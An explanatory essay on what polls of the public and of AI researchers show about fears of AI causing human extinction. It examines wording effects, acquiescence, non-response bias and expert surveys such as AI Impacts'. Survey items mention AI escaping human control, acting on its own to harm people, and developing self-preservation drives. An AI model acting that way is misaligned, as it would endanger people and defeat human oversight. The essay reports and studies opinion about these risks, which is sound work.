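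Roser left out surveys of opt-in panels, which anybody can join, because they can produce very biased results. In one such poll, one in five American respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, and only 3% agreed. The problem is probably worst for shocking or unusual opinions, since a few careless answers can outnumber the real ones. On a more ordinary question, whether AI is developing too fast, the two methods gave similar results. The polling firm YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, found that 65% thought so at the start of June. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, put the figure at 64% in October, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

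People who think AI is developing too fast may not be thinking about extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of what people expect. In June and July 2026, the center asked 1,320 adults how AI would affect the United States over the next ten years. In response, 39% expected a negative effect, 18% a positive one and 35% an equal mixture. People were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69% expected harm and 6% expected benefit, and they also expected AI to be bad for children's safety online and for jobs. Medical research, which the center had asked about in the spring, was the exception, with 57% expecting AI to help and 16% expecting it to do harm. None of these questions mentioned extinction, so the survey measures unease about AI but doesn't directly address the danger argument.

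People also expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In February 2026, 40% of Americans expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected it to harm them personally (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The gap was wider in a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, where 49% chose one of the top two levels of risk for society and 24% did so for themselves (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This gap makes more sense if people are thinking about others losing jobs or believing fake videos than if they have extinction in mind, since extinction would spare nobody.

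Americans are more pessimistic about AI than most. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), 35% of Americans call AI's present effect on society negative and 10% call it positive. They are also more pessimistic about disinformation and jobs than people in most of the 32 countries that Ipsos surveyed. Gallup found a similar pattern and named it the "Paradox of the Worried West". People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

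In the Annenberg survey, 54% of Americans who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Comparisons between wealthy and poorer countries don't show that using AI makes people afraid of it, because those countries differ in many other ways, including how much people feel they have to lose.

### Worry about extinction

In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Earlier questions may have raised these figures. YouGov had just asked the same people whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in its development, and the question about a pause mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

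YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people without this build-up. It asked first about human extinction from any cause, and let people say that AI could not possibly cause it, which 10% did. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. YouGov also tried three wordings of the question about a pause, one of which also gave the critics' case, and support varied only between 57% and 61%.

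The second poll also asked about eight other ways in which humanity might end. AI came fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned. Nuclear weapons and world war tied for first at 66%, followed by a pandemic at 53% and climate change at 52%. An act of God worried 42%, an asteroid 37%, a global inability to have children 31% and an alien invasion 25%. One person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine. Since a quarter of the public expressed some concern about an alien invasion, people evidently don't need to be very worried to answer "somewhat concerned".

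Only 43% had been concerned about the end of the human race when YouGov asked about it without naming a cause, but 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned that humanity will end, so at least 23% of the sample gave inconsistent answers. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when a specific story seems more plausible than the general claim that contains it. A pollster who names AI will therefore hear more concern than one who lets people think of the threats themselves.

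YouGov's 2026 polls may contain another example of this. In March, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In September, when YouGov asked about AI in particular, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Both shares were higher than the March figure, even though the March question also covered AI. The September warnings may account for some of the difference.

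Those figures come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares them with results from 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. Both groups have had the same opportunity to watch AI improve, so if only liberals have become more worried, the answers probably reflect politics as well as changes in the technology.

The highest recent figure is Quinnipiac's 73%, from September 2026, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The words "could", "potentially" and "threaten" each make it easier to express concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned. Roser concludes from the answers that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair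 if "a risk" includes a very small one.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of that 73% may therefore not have been thinking of a machine that escapes control. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

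Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" is ambiguous. People might mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they feel anxious about it. Nearly everyone should be concerned in the second sense. To distinguish anxiety from predictions, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on them and on society. In April 2023, it estimated that 72% of American adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. These figures may well have changed since then.

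### How likely people think it is

Questions about likelihood are less ambiguous, but the answers depend on the period they cover. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, which set no time limit, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would wipe out humanity. In a Rethink Priorities poll the same month, 22% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. "Somewhat" and "moderately" aren't quite the same, but most of the difference presumably comes from the time limits. Someone who thinks AI will probably end humanity, but only centuries from now, could answer yes to YouGov and no to Rethink Priorities.

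Respondents might also hide their real opinion for fear of seeming hysterical or naive. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said so themselves. People may be bad at guessing what others think, but the result gives little reason to suspect that many are hiding either belief or doubt.

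Later polls produced widely different results. In October 2025, 53% of American adults told YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, a week after Coxon's post, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents said there was a moderate risk.

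It isn't plausible that half the believers changed their minds over the winter and then changed back. Registered voters differ from adults in general, a "risk" can be much less probable than something "likely", and some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean something short of extinction. But the 53% is odd in other ways too.

### Can AI be less intelligent than us and beyond our control?

The 53% comes from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), a survey of 1,770 adults conducted from 23 to 27 October. The pollsters asked how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

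| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

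So 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% that it will escape human control. These add up to 124%. Since a sample contains only 100% of itself, at least 24% must have said that both were likely:

61% + 63% − 100% = 24%

The share of people who gave both answers could be anywhere from 24% to 61%. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 38% (0.61 × 0.63). Finding the exact figure would require each respondent's answers.

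The two statements can both be true, though they seem contradictory, especially as the prediction about control describes AI as "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore". The machines Wiener feared, for example, were fast rather than clever. A million copies of an AI as intelligent as an ordinary person, all working day and night, could also be very hard to control. Some of the 24% may have had something like this in mind.

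Others may have been uncertain. Someone could think there is an even chance that AI stays below human intelligence and an even chance that it overtakes us and escapes, and call both "somewhat likely". Most people who considered either prediction likely chose "somewhat likely" rather than "very likely". 22% thought it very likely that AI would never surpass us, and 25% thought it very likely that it would escape control. These add up to 47%, so possibly nobody in the sample thought both were very likely.

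Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a pollster suggests, is the explanation that would most weaken the poll. A majority called each of the five predictions likely, whether it was hopeful or frightening. Those percentages add up to 301%, so the average person called three of the five likely. The pollsters also gave no "not sure" option for these predictions. In the two questions just before, about AI's effect on people's own lives and on humanity, 17% and 13% chose "not sure". Many of those people probably had no firm opinion about the five predictions either, and "somewhat likely" is an easy answer for someone who wants to finish a long survey.

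A pollster can test for acquiescence by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 63% of one half think it likely that AI will escape human control, and 60% of the other half think it likely that AI will stay under human control. The two percentages should add up to about 100%, so the extra 23 points would come from acquiescence, uncertainty or something else other than a settled belief. Yahoo and YouGov did not include such a test.

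Eom and colleagues came closer, because they asked about opposed statements in the same survey. In it, 45% of people agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. These add up to only 80%, so there is no sign that most people were agreeing with everything. But this survey let people say they neither agreed nor disagreed, and about three in ten did so for each statement. In the Yahoo poll, people like that had to lean one way or the other.

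Two other answers in the Yahoo poll are harder to defend. Just before the five predictions, 47% of respondents said that AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity. But 53% then said that AI was likely to destroy humanity, so at least 6% thought this likely without expecting a mostly negative effect. A few of them may have expected a long period of benefits first, but it seems more likely that they hadn't thought much about either question.

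In the poll, a fifth of Americans called it very likely that AI will one day destroy humanity, and another third leaned that way when they had to choose. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) summarized this less accurately, saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day.

### Dread and the unknown

People's sense of risk often has little to do with how many deaths a hazard causes. *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in Science by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarises his years of research into what it does depend on. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as how new each was and whether those exposed could control it. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

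Most of the ratings fell into two groups, which Slovic called dread and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, fatal and capable of killing many people at once, and if those who bear the risk aren't those who benefit. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by science. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity mattered too, but less.

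Nuclear power scored high on both. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a panel of risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts put cars first, and their ranking followed the annual number of deaths fairly closely.

Today's AI would presumably score high on both too. It is new, even its makers can't fully explain how it works, and the feared disaster would be uncontrollable and would kill people who never agreed to the risk. From Slovic's findings, we would expect people to find AI frightening whether or not it was dangerous. Critics can therefore plausibly explain the polls without assuming that the public has understood any argument about instrumental convergence.

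But the explanation doesn't show that the fear is wrong, because some of the qualities that produce dread are good reasons for caution. A disaster that nobody can control or reverse is worse than one that people can. Slovic himself thought the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts', and included legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out. Counting past deaths is also a poor way to judge a technology whose worst accident hasn't happened, since it would have made nuclear weapons look harmless in July 1945, before the bombing of Hiroshima.

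If unfamiliarity makes people afraid, those who use AI should fear it less. The Annenberg figures for heavy users and non-users fit this. YouGov found the reverse for extinction in 2023, when 63% of people who used AI tools fairly often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain some of this, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65, and young people were presumably more likely to use AI. Slovic compared hazards using a group's average ratings, so his results help explain why people fear AI more than bicycles, but not why some people fear AI more than others do.

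### Scales of AI anxiety

To compare people, psychologists use scales, which combine answers to many questions into one score. To build a scale, they start with a long list of statements, ask experts to remove the unclear ones, and give the rest to a few hundred people, who say how strongly they agree with each. They then use factor analysis to group statements whose answers tend to vary together, and drop statements that don't fit any group. Ideally they repeat the analysis on a fresh sample, since a pattern found by searching may be due to chance.

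Wang and Wang used this approach in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022). Their scale has 21 statements in four groups, about learning to use AI, losing one's job to it, finding humanoid robots scary, and AI being misused or getting out of control. They called the last group "sociotechnical blindness", a term for forgetting that AI depends on people and institutions. The name is unfortunate because it implies that anyone who fears losing control of AI has overlooked something, which is what critics and their opponents disagree about.

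A scale has to be reliable, which means that it gives consistent results. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 in ordinary cases. If a scale has *k* statements and the average correlation between them is *r*, then in its standard form

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With 21 statements and a modest average correlation of 0.3, alpha is 0.90, which most psychologists would call excellent. With five statements and the same correlation, it is only 0.68. A high alpha may therefore be mainly a result of the scale's length. If every statement expresses fear, acquiescence also raises alpha, because people who agree with everything will look consistently anxious. Researchers can reduce this problem by including some reassuring statements and reversing their scores.

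Another test of reliability is to ask the same people again later. The Annenberg center did this with its question about AI's effect on the country, and the correlation between people's answers in the spring and the summer was 0.64. If nobody had really changed their mind, about a third of the variation between people would be noise. The answers are much more consistent than random ones would be, which is some evidence that people don't invent an opinion about AI on the spot.

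A scale must also be valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers check whether its scores correlate as expected with things such as general anxiety or avoiding AI, without merely duplicating another scale. Even a valid scale of AI anxiety may have little to do with fear of extinction. For example, someone who dreads learning new software but has never heard of superintelligence could score high on Wang and Wang's scale.

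A much shorter scale, by Sindermann and colleagues (2021), does include the statement that AI will destroy humankind. It combines responses to that statement with responses about being afraid of AI and expecting it to destroy jobs to give a fear score. Such a score is useful for comparing people or countries, but a rise in it wouldn't show which of the three responses had changed. No scale of this kind can measure whether the fear is justified.

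### If people think AI could kill everyone, why isn't it a bigger issue?

The Argument's poll of June 2026 has the clearest evidence on how voters rank AI against other issues. While 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included AI. Roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely therefore ranked AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of all other voters. Given the rounding, people who expect extinction from AI are hardly more likely than anyone else to treat it as a leading issue.

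Critics can reasonably infer that much of the fear is shallow, since people who believed AI would probably kill their children would surely rank it above petrol prices as a concern. Rethink Priorities, which takes the danger seriously, worried in 2023 that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions" formed only in response to the question. It also found that when people had to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, AI came last, with 4% choosing it and 42% choosing nuclear war.

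People's worries also give some support to critics who want more attention for present harms. In the same survey, expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted everyday worry better than expecting extinction did. People can picture losing a job and perhaps prepare for it, which is difficult to do with extinction.

People who worry about AI have several answers. The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because voters could name only two issues, and someone struggling to pay the rent may care about a third. A list of political issues also prompts people to think about what the government is doing now. And salience is a poor guide to danger. Hardly any voters would have named pandemics as their top issue in 2019, just before COVID-19 spread around the world. But voters have also ignored plenty of threats that never arrived, so this answer shows only that low salience isn't evidence of safety.

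The public also supports precautions on AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. But people give up nothing by supporting a rule in a poll, and politicians risk little by ignoring an opinion that few people base their vote on.

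Opinion may become more intense once AI affects people directly. The Annenberg center found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months of 2026, while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. People can see a data centre and expect it to affect their electricity bills. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compared AI to abortion: ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI. There might still be time after a crisis to regulate a technology that takes jobs, but not to prevent the disaster that MIRI expects.

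## How worried are AI researchers, and can surveys tell?

AI researchers know far more about AI than most voters, so both critics and people who fear AI cite surveys of them. In one large survey, the typical researcher put the chance that AI will cause extinction or something comparable at about 5%. In another, only about 3% of respondents named extinction as their main worry. Both results can be accurate. The harder questions are whether respondents resemble the researchers who didn't answer, and how much thought they put into a figure like 5%.

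### A poll about dates

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main societies. He asked when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, and 80 answered. Nobody expected it within ten years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni added the last two figures and wrote in MIT Technology Review that 92.5% thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline said experts didn't think it was a threat to humanity.

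Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni hadn't asked about a threat. Two fellows who expected superintelligence in 2050 would have given the same answer even if one thought it would kill everyone and the other thought it would cure cancer. Dafoe and Russell were right, although the poll contained some evidence about fear. The fellows who answered "never" presumably weren't afraid of superintelligence, and people who think a danger is decades away have some reason to worry about other things first.

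The two sides also disagreed about an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

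| Group | Answered | Average chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

On average, respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 18% and "on balance bad" another 13%, which Müller and Bostrom added to get their headline figure of about one in three. But two thirds of the 170 respondents had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. Weighted by group size, the average probability for "extremely bad" was about 22% among the conference-goers and about 7% among the Greek researchers and the most cited authors. This difference supports Etzioni's earlier complaint about the sample.

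However, 7% is a high probability for the end of humanity, and the most cited authors did not expect superintelligence any sooner than Etzioni's fellows did. Their median date for an even chance of human-level machines was 2050, and they gave only a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years after that. Most of them would probably have answered Etzioni's question with "more than 25 years" or "never". The same people can therefore expect superintelligence to be far off and still see a real chance of disaster.

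Researchers disagreed about the risk from AI as early as 1973. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported that year. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

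It would still be easy to make Etzioni's mistake with a more recent survey of 475 AAAI members. In that survey, 76% thought that enlarging current systems was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. This matters for arguments about the limits of current AI, but it doesn't show how dangerous the respondents think AGI would be.

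### How AI Impacts runs its survey

The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes her methods. In 2023 her team looked up everyone who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and wrote individually to the roughly 20,000 people whose contact details they could find. The invitation described the survey as being about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid people about $50 to take part. 2,778 researchers answered, or 15% of those contacted.

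The full list of questions would take hours to answer, so a computer randomly chose which ones each person saw. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction, and about 95% answered the version they saw. Some readers noticed that only a quarter of respondents had answered the version about extinction within a hundred years, and wrongly concluded that the rest had skipped it.

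The basic version of the question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or lead to an equally lasting and "severe disempowerment" of it. Another version added "within the next 100 years". The median (middle) answer to both was 5%. The third version asked about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10%.

Everyone also answered a question like Müller and Bostrom's, dividing 100% among five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

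The 5% figure has been stable across surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, gives the same median for an "extremely bad" outcome, 20% for "extremely good" and 25% for "on balance good". The typical researcher in 2016 was therefore hopeful overall. Half of those surveyed also thought it unlikely that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly build better machines, was broadly correct. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* again reports 5%, but notes that another team had found 2% with a similar question.

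ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. But their median estimate of the risk didn't rise. Perhaps researchers think the danger depends little on when such machines arrive, which would support Dafoe and Russell. Or 5% may be what people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

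In September 2026 Grace's team published the 2024 results in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. This may be a real increase, but 51% had already given that answer to one version of the question in 2023. The answers were about two years old when published, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the rogue agents and famous proofs of 2026.

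### Does the wording produce the worry?

The survey's results show that wording matters. In 2023, as well as asking when machines would outperform people at every *task*, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when it would be possible to fully automate every *occupation*. Researchers gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, a difference of 69 years, although the two questions sound almost the same because occupations are made up of tasks. Quoting only one of these dates is therefore misleading.

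The extinction questions have a smaller problem of the same kind. Loss of control is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but they were assigned at random, so it's unlikely that one group happened to be more worried. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, as it did when YouGov asked the public about nuclear weapons.

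Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, thinks the questions themselves are biased. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some ask respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

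He is right that a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible could answer 20% and still not be worried. A newspaper that prints the 20% without stating the assumption will mislead its readers. But this doesn't explain the 5%. The direct extinction questions don't ask anyone to assume that such machines will exist, so someone who thinks they are impossible can answer 0%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction, or what the AI could do and when. This makes the answers hard to interpret, since one person may be imagining a rogue superintelligence and another a dictator with a biological weapon. A more specific question would be easier to interpret but would miss every disaster it didn't describe. The loss-of-control result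 also suggests that specifying a mechanism can raise people's estimates.

Some researchers suspect that the survey's wording reflects the views of its funders. AI Impacts has received money from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on danger from AI. Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She also points out that much of it goes to paying respondents, and that it would be strange to accept an obligation to bias the results in exchange for $100,000 to spend on reducing bias. These arguments answer an accusation of cheating reasonably well, but they are weaker against the milder suspicion that people who already worry about extinction will think of more questions about it. Her best answer to that is that half of the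 respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction.

### The 85% who didn't answer

Non-response bias distorts a survey's results when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't. After *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 results, a commenter raised this concern, suggesting that many researchers may not be very worried about AI and that these may be the ones who never opened the survey.

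In theory, nonresponse could have a very large effect. Suppose exactly half of the 15% who answered gave extinction a chance of 5% or more. They would make up 7.5% of the people Grace contacted. If none of the other 85% agreed with them, the true share would be 7.5%, and if all of them agreed, it would be 92.5%. The answers alone can't narrow this range, so narrowing it depends on knowing why people didn't reply.

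Grace's main defence is that most people couldn't have known what the survey was about. The invitation didn't mention risk, and only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. People could see only three pages before they had to answer something, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If the subject annoyed many researchers, we would expect more of them to have left when it appeared.

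Some people did refuse because of their opinions, and Dietterich was one of them. He read through the questions and declined. A very small informal poll suggested to Grace that such people might be about 10% of the non-respondents. Suppose this is right, that every one of them would have answered 0%, and that the other non-respondents resemble those who took part. Then 8.5% of the people contacted are missing sceptics (10% of 85%), and the true median lies where

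8.5% + 91.5% × *p* = 50%

Here *p* is a position in the list of answers Grace received, sorted from lowest to highest. It is about 45%, so the true median would be the answer 45% of the way up the list instead of the one in the middle. According to AI Impacts, that answer is also 5%. So many people chose 5% that moderate changes in the sample don't shift the median.

Worried researchers may also have been especially keen to take part. Grace agrees that this is probably true of people who work on AI safety, but thinks there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. She found that the median was also 5% among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most.

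This is strong evidence that the 5% did not come from AI safety enthusiasts. It is weaker evidence against the opposite bias, since researchers who find the subject silly may also have thought little about it and be less likely to spend 15 minutes on it. The information about non-respondents is mildly reassuring. Women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers who studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk.

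Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that the people who do reply are more junior, get less email and are more eager to be heard. She also objects that Grace invited authors from six technical venues but left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish at those conferences may well care more about discrimination than about extinction, and following up with non-respondents would not have reached them.

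Another difficulty is that, in Grace's survey, people who had barely considered the question also said 5%. This helps answer the charge that fanatics filled in the survey, but it also means that someone can arrive at the typical expert answer with little thought. If people who have studied the matter for years give the same number as people who have barely considered it, the number probably doesn't reflect much study.

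### What does a guess of 5% mean?

AI researchers use probabilities at work, but few have practice at forecasting events that have never happened. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely might write 5% because it looks like a small number, when one in a million would be closer to what they believe. The question with five outcomes could encourage this, because a person dividing 100 points among five boxes may feel that leaving one empty would be dogmatic.

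Dietterich doubts that most respondents are doing a careful risk analysis, and notes that nobody asks them to back up their predictions. Grace largely agrees. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and doesn't think they are very reliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, the survey disproves something people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be very reassuring if it were true. Second, governments will make decisions about AI whether or not anyone has a good model, so they are already relying on somebody's guess.

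Her first reason is convincing even if the numbers are inaccurate. If everyone who said 5% really meant 0.5%, thousands of people in the field would still decline to say that AI is safe. Her second reason depends on AI researchers guessing better than other people, and the survey can't show that they do.

### Why hardly anyone's top worry is extinction

A team at University College London studied how researchers see AI's risks without asking them for probabilities. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. About 3% named extinction. Cian O'Donovan and his co-authors published the survey in 2025, and critics often contrast it with Grace's.

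But the two surveys measure different things. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and be almost certain that AI will spread misinformation. She may well say that misinformation worries her most, because she expects to see it. If a hundred researchers like her took both surveys, Grace would correctly report a median of 5%, and the London team would correctly report that nobody's main worry was extinction.

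An open question also requires people to think of extinction themselves, while the Grace survey includes it in the question. The London question therefore gives a better idea of what is on researchers' minds, but it can't show how many would call extinction a serious possibility if asked.

Still, the two results are in some tension. The world has more than eight billion people, so a 5% chance of everyone dying amounts to over 400 million expected deaths. Few people who took that figure literally would worry more about misinformation. The 3% is therefore some evidence that many researchers don't feel about their 5% as they would about a 5% chance of their house burning down tonight. They may think the danger is far away or that somebody else will deal with it, or they may not really believe the number.

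The London survey isn't more representative. Only 4% of the people invited completed it, compared with 15% for Grace's, and AI Impacts adds that about 20% of the completed surveys were excluded. A critic who dismisses the 5% because of non-response should be at least as suspicious of the 3%.

### Do researchers know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how much AI experts know about the case for worrying. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. All of them knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence, one of the most important steps in the argument that AI is dangerous, or had heard only the name. The abstract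 gives the share who had heard of it as just 21%, but the results imply that at least 37% had.

They might still know the idea. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

Field's other results show a divided profession. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since a danger can deserve attention even if others exaggerate it, but a headline citing only one of the numbers could misrepresent the people who hold both. Thirty-five percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

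Respondents who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to trust that it could be switched off and to think the risks were overstated. Others expected AI to develop drives of its own and thought researchers should be concerned. The people least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried, and Field concludes that explaining these concepts better might help.

That may be true, but the correlation could also arise because people who find the danger plausible go on to read about it, while those who find it implausible don't. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers from an AI safety fellowship he belonged to. They disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, scoring 1.57 on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They made up only about a tenth of the 111 respondents, but a small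 group with extreme answers can greatly strengthen a correlation in a sample of that size.

### Forecasters and safety leaders

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

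| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. This design answers part of Dietterich's objection, because experts can respond without accepting that very capable AI is coming. An expert could get a single figure for the century by weighting each column by the probability of its scenario. For example, one who held the median views and gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress the other 75% would get 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

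That is similar to the 5% in Grace's surveys, but the two figures measure different things. This one covers a disaster that killed a billion people, which wouldn't count as extinction, and leaves out a peaceful but permanent loss of human power, which Grace's surveys include. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the two groups have similar views.

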